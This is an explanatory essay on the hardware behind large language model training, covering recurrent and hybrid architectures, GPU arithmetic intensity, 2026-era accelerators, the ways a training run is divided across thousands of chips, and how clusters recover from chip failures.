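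Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, accepted the serial chain but used it sparingly. They doubt that repeated guessing is practical at scale without the diagonal restriction, and they say this restriction gives up much of the benefit of nonlinearity. Replacing a single layer of an existing model with their nonlinear one improved accuracy about as much as replacing all its recurrent layers, while keeping training speed within 6% of the original. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) instead makes each update shallower so that every step in the chain takes less time.

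### Hybrids

Recurrent networks would be poor at looking up a particular earlier token even if they trained faster, because a state of fixed size cannot hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text. Attention is good at this kind of lookup. Merrill, Li and colleagues describe a program that swaps several variables many times and then uses one of them to pick an item from a long list. Predicting the result requires both tracking the swaps and looking up the item. The researchers proved that a model with both recurrent and attention layers can do this at any length, and that a model with only one kind cannot, assuming the usual conjecture about transformers.

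They then trained Olmo Hybrid, which has three linear recurrent layers for every attention layer, and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. It scored 2.5 points lower on code after the main phase of training, but slightly higher after a further phase. The two models are unusually well matched for a comparison at this size, though the team also made a few small changes to the training settings. The recurrent layers replaced layers whose attention was limited to nearby tokens, so the result does not show that they are better than full attention.

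The two kinds of layer also seem to work together. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid language models, the recurrent layers help build the query that the attention layers use for lookup.

Some of the largest models are now hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with attention. Tan, Shen and colleagues (*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026) examined eleven leading models with downloadable weights in September 2026. Five had recurrent layers, including Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a version of Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion. All eleven kept some form of attention that can retrieve individual tokens. The Chinese developer MiniMax, however, tried a hybrid and then went back to attention alone.

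### Did transformers win on merit?

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at large matrix products, and the field took off only after researchers began using graphics chips (GPUs). In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team completed the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

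There is good evidence that hardware helped transformers as well. Vaswani and colleagues cited parallel training as a main reason for dropping recurrence. They also chose their method of scoring keys over another of similar theoretical complexity because it could use highly optimised matrix multiplication code.

Hardware may also explain part of the gap in quality. Mishra and colleagues argue that older recurrent networks did badly at language mainly because their states were small, rather than because they were nonlinear. Enlarging the state was impractical because the weight matrix grows with the square of the state's length and soon no longer fits in a chip's fastest memory. Newer recurrent designs with larger states compete well with transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xLSTM, one such design, reached a lower loss than transformers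 for the same compute, in models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The team includes an inventor of the original LSTM and so may not be impartial, but the ParaRNN results also suggest that recurrent networks can compete with transformers.

However, transformers also beat convolutional networks, which trained in parallel and suited GPUs too. In the 2017 comparison, the convolutional network scored 25.2 BLEU on English-to-German translation, while the base transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the compute. Transformers can also look up any earlier token, an advantage that a model with a small fixed state would lack on any chip.

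The most plausible explanation is that designs had to train in parallel to compete at large scale, and the best of those that did won out. The return of recurrence supports this, since nearly all the recurrent layers in today's leading models are linear and train in parallel. A better serial design may still have lost because it lacked suitable chips. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

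*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) addresses a similar worry by arguing that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that do not exist yet. For recurrence, researchers have mostly adapted algorithms to existing chips instead. Designers of linear recurrent layers now process text in chunks so that most of the work becomes matrix multiplication, which those chips do best.

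## Why do graphics chips suit this work?

In most programs on an ordinary computer, the next instruction often depends on the result of the last one. Designers of the computer's main processor, the CPU, therefore try to make it run a single sequence of instructions, called a thread, as quickly as possible. They give much of the chip to caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, and to circuits that guess which way a program will branch.

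A graphics processing unit, or GPU, began as a chip for colouring pixels. Millions of pixels need much the same calculation and few of them depend on each other, so GPU designers could leave out much of the caching and control circuitry and fit in more arithmetic units. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) describe this trade-off in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. Their gaming card had 240 cores, while the CPU they compared it with had two.

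### Working while data is on its way

Reading a number from a GPU's main memory takes hundreds of clock cycles. A CPU avoids most such delays by keeping useful data in its caches, while a GPU relies mainly on keeping many threads ready and switching to another whenever one has to wait. Suppose each thread computes for 10 cycles and then waits 400 for its next number. One thread would keep an arithmetic unit busy about 2% of the time, but 41 threads taking turns would keep it busy all the time. NVIDIA's H100, the GPU on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, can hold about 270,000 threads at once.

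This only works if there are enough independent calculations to fill the threads. The calculations should also be alike, because an NVIDIA GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. If half of a group takes one branch of a program and half takes another, the group has to go through both. A matrix product has no such branches, and its millions of entries can be calculated independently. A program with a single long chain of steps would usually run faster on a CPU.

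### How much arithmetic each byte supports

Switching between threads hides the delay before data arrives, but it doesn't increase how much data memory can deliver per second. Whether that is enough depends on the calculation's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it does for each byte it moves to or from memory.

Multiplying two matrices with d rows and d columns produces d² entries, and each entry takes d multiplications and about as many additions. The total is about 2d³ FLOP. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, so it moves at least 3d² numbers. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* uses the same two counts. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, which gives

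arithmetic intensity = 2d³ / (2 × 3d²) = d / 3

An H100 can do about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it must do about 296 FLOP per byte moved to run at full speed. This requires matrices with about 890 rows and columns. With 300, the arithmetic units would run at most at about a third of their peak speed. In practice the matrices should be larger, since the chip often has to load the same number more than once. Epoch AI considers the time spent moving data negligible when the matrices have more than about 10 million entries in total, or about 1,800 rows and columns each.

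By contrast, multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers takes only 2d² FLOP, but the chip still has to read all d² weights, or 2d² bytes. The intensity is about one FLOP per byte however large the matrix is, so an H100 would reach only about 0.3% of its peak speed.

A model that handles one token at a time is in this position. If it handles b tokens together, the chip can use each weight b times after loading it, and the intensity rises to almost b (as long as b is much smaller than d). This is the main reason large batches make the chip efficient. For a 16,384 by 16,384 weight matrix, an H100 needs at least about 307 tokens at once. The largest batches for Llama 3.1 405B had 16.8 million tokens. Divided equally among 16,384 GPUs, that would be 1,024 tokens each, a little over three times the minimum.

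### Matrix units and shorter numbers

Moving numbers inside a chip also takes time and energy. An ordinary arithmetic unit fetches two numbers for each multiplication, while a matrix unit fetches two small blocks of numbers and multiplies them as matrices. Two 16 by 16 blocks contain 512 numbers, and multiplying them takes 4,096 multiplications, so the unit uses each number 16 times.

One kind of matrix unit is the systolic array, a grid of multipliers that each hold one weight. Inputs move across the grid from left to right, one cell per clock tick, while partial sums move down. For example, a 2 by 2 grid might hold the weights 4 and 1 in the top row and 5 and 6 in the bottom row, and receive the inputs 2 and 3. At the first tick, the top-left cell multiplies 2 by 4 and passes 8 down. At the second tick, the bottom-left cell multiplies 3 by 5 and adds the 8, which gives the first output,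 23. Meanwhile, the input 2 has moved to the top-right cell, which multiplies it by 1 and passes 2 down. At the third tick, the bottom-right cell multiplies 3 by 6 and adds the 2, which gives the second output, 20. The grid has read each input once and used it twice, and a grid with 256 columns would use it 256 times.

NVIDIA first put matrix units, called tensor cores, in its GPUs in 2017. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes every generation since then as adding another piece of hardware to fix the bottleneck that the previous one exposed. NVIDIA next added an engine for moving blocks of data, and then a special memory to hold running totals.

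Shorter numbers help in two ways. They take fewer bytes to move, and they need smaller multipliers, because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A common 16-bit format has 8 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in the standard 32-bit format, so its multiplier can be about a ninth of the size. NVIDIA gives these peak speeds for its current GPU, Rubin, which can move 19.2 trillion bytes per second to and from memory:

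| Number format | Trillion FLOP/s | FLOP per byte needed to stay busy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 130 | 7 |
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 208 |
| 8-bit | 17,500 | 911 |
| 4-bit (training) | 35,000 | 1,823 |

As the numbers get shorter, the last column rises faster than the matrix size needed to keep the chip busy, because each byte holds more numbers. Rubin needs square matrices with about 625 rows at 16 bits, and about 1,370 at either 8 or 4 bits.

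Shorter number formats increase rounding error. In the 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a running total of ones would never get past 256. Chips therefore usually multiply short numbers but add up the products in a longer format. Training tolerates rounding error better than many scientific calculations do, because the gradient from a batch is already a noisy estimate.

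### How researchers found this out

Raina and colleagues trained an early type of neural network on the gaming card and on the two-core CPU. The smallest network took 497 seconds per million examples on the CPU and 39 seconds on the GPU. The largest, with 45 million weights, took 35 hours on the CPU and 29 minutes on the GPU. The GPU was therefore 13 times faster on the smallest network and 73 times faster on the largest.

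They attributed the increase to the larger matrices, which gave the GPU more independent work to switch between, but most of it seems to have come from the CPU becoming less efficient, perhaps because the weights no longer fitted in its caches. The largest network had 76 times as many weights as the smallest, but it took the GPU only 45 times as long and the CPU 252 times as long.

The GPU's advantage fell to about 10 times on a design with many small matrices. When it multiplied two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the time, and copying data between the card and the computer's main memory took the rest. To reduce the time spent copying, the researchers kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent examples over in large groups.

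Three years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image recognition contest with a network now known as AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had 60 million weights and was too large to train on one gaming card with 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers split it between two cards that exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

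Google trained its cat-recognising network of the same year, which had over a billion weights, on 16,000 processor cores across 1,000 machines. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a network of similar size in a couple of days on three servers with four GPUs each (12 in all, not the four that Hooker mentions). The team also trained a network with 11 billion weights on 16 servers.

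Fast GPUs made the connections between machines a bottleneck. For a network with 250 million weights, a GPU could compute the gradient for an image in milliseconds, but sending that gradient, about a gigabyte of data, over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues instead used InfiniBand, a type of network from supercomputing. At its maximum speed of 56 gigabits per second, sending the gradient would take about a seventh of a second.

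They also changed the neural network to suit the chip. Each neuron took input from a small patch of the image, and their first program for this reached 300 billion FLOP/s on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the neurons into blocks that shared a patch, which turned the calculation into a series of ordinary matrix products. With blocks of 96 neurons and batches of 96 images, the speed rose to between 700 and 885 billion FLOP/s.

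Google meanwhile designed a chip specifically for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit or TPU, and began using it in 2015. The first version was a systolic array of 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit numbers and could do 92 trillion operations per second. It could run trained models but not train them. On Google's own models it was 15 to 30 times as fast as a CPU or GPU of the time, partly because the GPU had to use small batches to answer users quickly. Google added training with the second version in 2017.

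### The chips of late 2026

Google now makes one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and another for running models, the TPU 8i (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*). The TPU 8t has more arithmetic capacity and faster links between chips, while the TPU 8i has more memory bandwidth. Each can also do the other's job, but less efficiently. Amazon's current training chip is Trainium3, and its figures below come from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). Google gives totals for a whole group of TPUs, so the figures per TPU are averages.

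| Chip | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | Memory | Chips in one closely linked group |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits, 17,500 at 8 bits | 288 GB | 72 |
| Google TPU 8t | About 12,600 at 4 bits | About 210 GB | 9,600 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 at 8 bits | 144 GB | 144 |

In China, Huawei introduced a system in 2025 that links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. Each chip was much slower than NVIDIA's best at the time, and Huawei made up for this by connecting more of them, which takes more electricity.

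The groups differ in how they connect the chips. NVIDIA's rack uses switches that let any of the 72 GPUs reach any other directly. According to Converge Digest, the TPU 8t uses a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. Messages between distant chips pass through other chips on the way. A grid can include far more chips, but it suits regular exchanges between neighbours better than messages between arbitrary pairs.

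Meta trains its language models on NVIDIA GPUs, and *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the 72 GPUs in a group as acting like a single accelerator. The rack behaves this way if the software divides the work so that each GPU mainly uses its own memory, because data moves more slowly between GPUs. A Rubin GPU can exchange data with its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, with the other GPUs in the rack at 3, and with the rest of the data centre at 0.45.

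Chips' arithmetic speed has been growing faster than their memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can supply data. StorageReview lists Blackwell Ultra, the generation before Rubin, at 10,000 trillion FLOP/s for 4-bit training and about 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast at arithmetic but has only 2.4 times the bandwidth. NVIDIA stated a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second when it launched Rubin in January 2026, and has since lowered that figure to 19.2 without lowering the stated arithmetic speed.

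Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, should again increase arithmetic speed more than bandwidth. It should have ten times the arithmetic speed of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the bandwidth between chips, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). Amazon plans to release it in the second half of 2027, in groups of up to 1,152 chips. Unless models use shorter numbers, each new generation has to do more arithmetic with each number it loads, which requires larger matrices or more tokens per chip.

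### Fitting chips and models to each other

Chip designers now start from the needs of particular models. Vahdat reports that Google chose the bandwidth of its data-centre network to suit how engineers divide the training of trillion-parameter models, and sized the TPU 8i's on-chip memory to hold the keys and values that attention uses.

Meta went further in a chip for recommendation models, which choose the posts and videos that people see. These models keep over 99% of their parameters in lookup tables spread across many chips, which constantly exchange data. On a GPU, the programs that handle these exchanges run on the same processors as the training arithmetic, so both slow down. Meta's chip, described in *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026), has 16 separate engines for communication and network connections inside its own package. Heavy communication slows its large matrix products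 by less than 0.5%.

Model designers also adapt their models to chips. Amazon's language model Ergo, released in December 2026, uses an unusually simple nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest. According to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, this function mainly makes the model faster to run, because it needs one fewer matrix product than the function most open models use.

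A more specialised chip is harder to use for other things, and it needs its own software. Chen, Shan and Gao describe Amazon's Trainium as designed from the start around blocks of matrices, whereas NVIDIA added matrix units to a chip built to run many threads. They say writing software for Trainium used to be a huge challenge. In their tests of coding agents, Trainium3 now generates tokens more cheaply than any competitor except Rubin. The tests covered running models, not training them, and Amazon engineers helped validate the experiments.

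Other designs give up memory capacity to gain speed by storing data in SRAM, memory that sits on the chip beside the arithmetic units. This suits generating text, because producing one token at a time involves little arithmetic for each weight. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Ergo generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone, and up to 2,200 when a second chip with SRAM takes over generation. NVIDIA also combines Rubin with the Groq 3 chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes each as suited to a different phase of the work.

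SRAM takes up far more space per bit than ordinary memory. The TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of ordinary memory but only 384 megabytes of SRAM. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters would take 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so storing them all in SRAM would require more than 1,400 of these chips. Training needs even more memory, for gradients and the optimiser's records. Its large batches also already make good use of each weight loaded from ordinary memory. Epoch AI nevertheless suggests that keeping the weights in SRAM could become practical for training if the number of chips in a run keeps growing faster than the models, because each chip would then store fewer weights.

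## How is one training run divided among thousands of chips?

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, nearly three times the memory of a Rubin GPU. Training needs another several times that amount for gradients and the optimiser's records. Developers therefore have to divide the model, as well as the batch, among chips. They can divide the work by example, matrix slice, layer, expert or position in a text. These methods differ mainly in what the chips send each other and how often.

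### Data parallelism

In the simplest form of data parallelism, every chip has a full copy of the weights, processes its own share of the batch and exchanges gradients with the others once per step.

The exchange is an all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers from many chips and gives every chip the total. One chip could collect all the gradients, add them and send back the result, but with 1,000 chips it would have to receive 999 full gradients while the others waited. A better method shares out the adding. Suppose four chips each have a gradient for 400 weights. They divide it into four blocks of 100, and each chip takes charge of one block. It receives the other three chips' versions of that block and adds them to its own, which gives it the final total for 100 weights. It then receives the other three totals from the chips that computed them. Each chip has received 300 numbers twice,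 or 1.5 for each of the 400 weights. With N chips, each half of the exchange delivers (N − 1)/N of a gradient to every chip, so

numbers received per chip for each parameter = 2(N − 1) / N

For 100 chips this is 1.98, and it never quite reaches 2.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that N chips passing partial sums to each other cannot do better than 2(N − 1) messages for each weight, an average of just under two per chip. Each message can add at most one more chip's number to a partial sum, so at least N − 1 messages must arrive before any chip has the total. The other N − 1 chips then need at least one more message each. Network switches that do some of the adding can roughly halve the amount each chip receives.

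As developers add chips, the amount of data each chip exchanges hardly rises, but its share of the arithmetic falls because the same batch is split among more chips. Communication therefore takes a growing share of the time. If each chip held a full copy of Llama 3.1 405B, it would receive about 810 billion numbers per step, or 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Some of the GPUs in Prometheus, Meta's largest cluster, have network connections of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, according to Lee and colleagues. At that speed the exchange would take 16 seconds, while 16,384 GPUs need only about six seconds for the arithmetic. If 128 chips shared each copy of the model, each would exchange gradients for only 3.2 billion weights, which takes about 0.13 seconds. Chips can also overlap much of the communication with arithmetic by sending the gradients for the last layers while they compute those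 for earlier ones.

Plain data parallelism also wastes memory by storing the same optimiser records with every copy of the model. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, which at 32 bits each take up 3.2 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. Updating the weights between the two halves of the all-reduce avoids this duplication. After the first half, each chip has the final gradient for its own block of weights, so it can update that block. In the second half, the chips send each other the new weights instead of the gradient totals. Each chip then needs optimiser records only for its own block. With 128 copies, the records take 25 gigabytes per copy instead of 3.2 terabytes, and the chips exchange no more numbers than before. OpenAI describes a method called ZeRO that also splits up the weights and gradients, which chips fetch as needed.

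### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides a single matrix multiplication among chips. If the weight matrix is split by columns, each chip computes only some of the entries in the result. The chips can instead each compute part of the sum for every entry, but then no entry is correct until they add their results together.

Developers can combine column and row splits to reduce the number of exchanges between chips. In the part of a transformer layer that follows attention, they split the first weight matrix by columns and the next by rows. Each chip's results from the first multiplication are the ones its rows need in the second, and the nonlinear function in between treats each number separately, so the chips don't need to exchange anything between the two multiplications. After the second multiplication the chips have partial sums, which they combine with an all-reduce.

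According to Epoch AI, the chips exchange data after every one or two multiplications, more often than in any other method. With two exchanges per layer in each direction, a model with 126 layers needs 504 exchanges for every group of examples. The chips usually have to wait for each exchange, because the next multiplication needs the result.

If eight chips share every layer of Llama 3.1 405B, each spends about six seconds on arithmetic for a passage of 8,192 tokens, at the speed Meta measured, and receives about 237 gigabytes from the others. Receiving that data over a connection of 100 gigabytes per second adds 2.4 seconds, and a faster chip would spend an even larger share of its time waiting. Rubin's links inside a rack are nearly seven times as fast as its links to the rest of the data centre, and a connection faster by that ratio would cut the wait to about a third of a second. To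 keep the wait short, developers confine tensor parallelism to a group of directly linked chips. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) includes this constraint in its plans for Meta's clusters.

Slicing a weight matrix along its longer side works best with only a few chips, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that roughly square tiles need less communication when there are many. With square tiles, the data each chip receives is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of chips. Using four times as many chips therefore halves each chip's communication but cuts its arithmetic to a quarter, so chips still spend a larger share of their time waiting for data.

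### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each chip, or stage, holds different layers of the network and passes its output to the next. If a whole batch went through 16 stages as a single unit, only one stage would work at a time, and each would be idle about 94% of the time. Developers therefore split the batch into micro-batches, so a stage can start on the next micro-batch as soon as it has passed on the previous one.

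Some waiting remains at the start and end. Let p be the number of stages and m the number of micro-batches, and suppose a stage needs one unit of time for each micro-batch. In the forward pass, the last stage waits p − 1 units for its first micro-batch to arrive and then works for m units. The other stages do the same amount of work and finish earlier, so they are idle just as long. The backward pass is the same in reverse, which gives

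idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, chips are idle 48% of the time (15/31). Increasing the number of micro-batches to 128 reduces this to 10% (15/143).

The batch size limits the number of micro-batches. If 128 copies of a model share a batch of 2,048 passages, each copy gets 16 passages, so even micro-batches of one passage leave the chips idle nearly half the time. Splitting the passages would make the matrix products smaller, and chips would have to read their weights from memory more often to do the same arithmetic. Larger batches help, but they can speed up learning only to a limited extent.

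Developers can also change the schedule by interleaving the pipeline, so that each stage has several separate sets of layers and every micro-batch goes through the whole line of chips several times. For example, if 16 stages divide 128 layers, each could hold four pairs from different depths instead of eight consecutive layers. Each visit is shorter, so the stages fill up sooner. With 16 micro-batches, this reduces the idle share from 48% to 19%, because each micro-batch now counts four times in the formula.

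The drawback is that each micro-batch needs 63 transfers in each direction instead of 15. That is usually acceptable because a transfer contains just one list of numbers per token. For a passage of 8,192 tokens in Llama 3.1 405B, each transfer is 268 megabytes and takes under three milliseconds at 100 gigabytes per second.

The 2024 scheduling method fills idle time with weight-gradient calculations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report that this removes the idle time completely if there are at least 2p − 1 micro-batches for p stages, or 31 for 16 stages. The method needs about twice as much memory as interleaving.

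### Experts and long texts

Mixture-of-experts models can be divided by placing different experts on different chips. Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters and 256 experts but uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Spreading its 256 experts evenly over 64 chips would put four on each chip.

In each expert layer, a small routing calculation picks the experts for each token. The chips send the token's list of numbers to those experts and then merge the results, so each layer needs two exchanges. The messages are fairly small, but their destinations change from token to token, and any chip may have to reach any other. Demand can also be uneven, and then the other chips must wait for those with popular experts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume perfectly balanced demand and one expert per token,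 which they acknowledge is optimistic. In their model, sending a token to its next expert can double as the transfer to the next pipeline stage, so dividing the work by expert and by pipeline stage share much of their communication. When several experts process the same token, the chips also have to add up the results.

Sequence parallelism splits a long text by position. Each chip needs memory only for its own part, but the chips have to exchange keys and values in every attention layer. The work can also be uneven, since each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. If 16 chips take equal parts in order, the last makes about 31 times as many comparisons as the first. Giving each chip one early piece and one late piece of the text balances the work.

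### Why developers combine them

Each method requires more communication as it divides the work more ways, while multiplying the number of ways each method divides the work gives the total number of chips. Dividing the work among 4,096 chips by examples alone requires 4,096 copies of the model. The training run for Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter language model released in 2023, instead used 64 copies, each split into 8 pipeline stages, with 8 chips sharing the matrices in each stage. The total was 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

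The chips in an all-reduce receive a total of 2(N − 1) numbers for each parameter, where N is now the number of copies. Falcon's 64 copies therefore exchanged about 23 trillion numbers per step, while 4,096 copies would have exchanged 65 times as many. Splitting the model into stages and slices also added communication, but each split divided the work only eight ways.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate which mix of parallelism methods moves the least data as a cluster grows. With 16 times as many chips, the best mix has twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as many chips for each matrix. Tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix across chips, grows fastest because its total communication rises only with the square root of the number of chips. The calculation assumes that all links are equally fast, but in real clusters the fast links connect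 only nearby chips. Falcon used eight-way tensor parallelism, which matched the eight GPUs that a typical server of its generation linked directly.

Developers therefore assign the most frequent exchanges to the fastest links:

| Method | What chips exchange | How often | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results | After every one or two multiplications | Inside a rack |
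| Expert | Lists of numbers for tokens | Twice in each expert layer | Inside a rack, if the experts fit |
| Sequence | Keys and values | In every attention layer | Inside a rack or between nearby racks |
| Pipeline | One list of numbers per token | At each boundary between stages | Between racks |
| Data | Gradients | Once a step | Between racks or buildings |

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta divides a training run across a cluster too large for one building. Compared with latency inside a rack, latency is 7 times as high between neighbouring racks, 15 times as high between zones of a building, and 30 times as high between buildings. The links between zones and between buildings also have less capacity. If all the GPUs used these links at once, they could send 2.8 times as much data as the links can carry.

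Meta keeps all the GPUs for one copy of the model, often thousands, in a single zone or building and puts other copies in other buildings. Only gradients have to travel between buildings, once per training step. Each step takes about 20 seconds, so even a thirtyfold increase in latency hardly matters.

Prometheus, in Ohio, also occupies several buildings. According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), the GPUs in a building could typically send 4.5 times as much data as the links to the layer connecting the buildings can carry. The connections between two regions of a cluster can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second, which would be 160 to 480 gigabits per second per GPU if 100,000 GPUs shared them. Splitting a run across distant sites is harder.

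### When a chip fails

All the chips have to finish each step together, so one fault can stop the whole run. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* reports that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days. That is about one failure every three hours, or roughly one for every 51,000 hours of GPU time.

The rate was much the same in 2026. Lee and colleagues reported in October that runs on Prometheus went about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, and that later fixes had raised this to more than 54,000. Meta may have counted interruptions slightly differently for Llama, but each GPU's reliability seems to have changed little in two years, while runs have grown. At 47,000 GPU-hours, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes, and a run on the million GPUs that Meta plans for Prometheus would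 stop about every three minutes.

Most interruptions come from hardware. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions in a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs to hardware-related faults. The GPUs' main memory was the largest single cause, at 23%. Faulty arithmetic units had once been the most common cause but were down to 7%, partly because Meta had become quicker to remove malfunctioning GPUs.

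Finding the faulty machine is difficult when tens of thousands of others are waiting for it. Meta's software records which GPUs have joined each exchange and traces which ones are waiting for which. If the run is merely slow, the software looks for the GPU that spends the least time in exchanges. A slow GPU joins each exchange last, when the others are ready, so it hardly waits. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, the software identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

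Some faults corrupt a calculation without stopping it. An all-reduce can then spread the error to every copy of the model. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers traced 37 interruptions from similar numerical errors to just seven servers, and some investigations took days.

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), an account of Meta's training on AMD chips, calls silent corruption the hardest reliability problem to control and reports that it grows with the size of the cluster. Meta's software repeats calculations to see whether the results match. It then compares the GPUs within a server, and if one GPU's results differ from those of all the others, it removes the server from service. When run on new servers before they join the cluster, the same check catches more than twice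 as much silent corruption as the manufacturer's tool.

### Restarts and spare chips

To avoid starting again from the beginning after a failure, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser's records. The run then goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Quirk and colleagues plan for a checkpoint every 250 seconds, one minute to detect a fault and six minutes to restart. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so each failure delays the run by about nine minutes.

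A run on 100,000 GPUs that stopped every 28 minutes would lose about a third of its time. A run on 32,000 equally reliable GPUs would stop every 88 minutes and lose about a tenth. Lee and colleagues report that more than 85% of the time on Prometheus was productive during pre-training, the main phase of learning from text, and more than 90% during reinforcement learning.

Restarting also takes longer in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections took 17 seconds among 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds among 98,000. The first step after a restart can also take several minutes. They estimated that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need 10 minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for training.

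Spare chips shorten the wait for a replacement. Meta's scheduler could take up to five minutes to find new machines for a stopped run, and keeping a few GPUs on standby removed most of that delay. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator of cluster failures, describes a cheaper option in which some spare servers do other work until the training run needs them. The run then has to wait for those jobs to clear out.

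Quirk and colleagues modelled several ways to place spares in a cluster of about 74,000 GPUs. If the racks contain no spares, one failed two-GPU tray takes its whole rack out of the run, so 8.6% of the cluster's capacity has to be in spare racks. In the best arrangement, 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack work and eight are spares, and only 1.4% of capacity has to be in spare racks. This leaves more GPUs idle in total, but the working ones run 3.4% faster because they can use some of the power that the idle ones don't need, and overall output is about 2% higher. Dividing racks into groups of 18 GPUs would reduce the need for spares, but the model would train more slowly because fewer chips would share the fastest links.

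### Training on without one copy

Another approach is to let the rest of the run continue. If one of 50 copies of a model drops out, the other 49 can still average their gradients, and the result is a valid gradient for a slightly smaller batch. Salpekar and colleagues built a system that does this. The copies exchange only gradients, so the system can remove one without rebuilding the connections inside the others.

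The repaired copy has to catch up with weights that change at every step. While the other copies compute the next step, it loads the current weights from their GPUs, then joins the exchange with a gradient of zero. The zero doesn't change the sum, but the repaired copy receives the same total as the others and applies the same update, so its weights match theirs from then on. Otherwise, the healthy copies would have to wait for it to load the weights.

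On 98,000 GPUs, the system reduced the delay after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the productive share of time from 44% to 80%. The evidence that it does not harm the model is less direct, because it is extrapolated from runs on 256 GPUs. In those runs, missing copies made training more variable but did not significantly change the model's final quality. Scaling each update in proportion to the square root of the number of examples in the batch smoothed out the variation.

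## How many chips can one run use before more stop helping?

Meta lost little efficiency when it doubled the number of GPUs training Llama 3.1 405B, but further doublings would eventually leave each chip with too few tokens to work efficiently. Developers can enlarge the batch to compensate, but beyond a certain size a larger batch barely reduces the number of steps. Each step also takes some minimum time, however many chips they add.

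### Why averaging more examples stops helping

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. Suppose the true gradient for a weight is 1, but gradients from single examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 100. One example then gives almost no information about which way to move the weight. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it is 10 for a batch of 100, 1 for a batch of 10,000 and 0.1 for a batch of a million. Increasing the batch from 100 to 10,000 turns a near-random guess into a useful estimate, but increasing it to a million takes another hundred times as much arithmetic and only refines a direction that was already roughly right.

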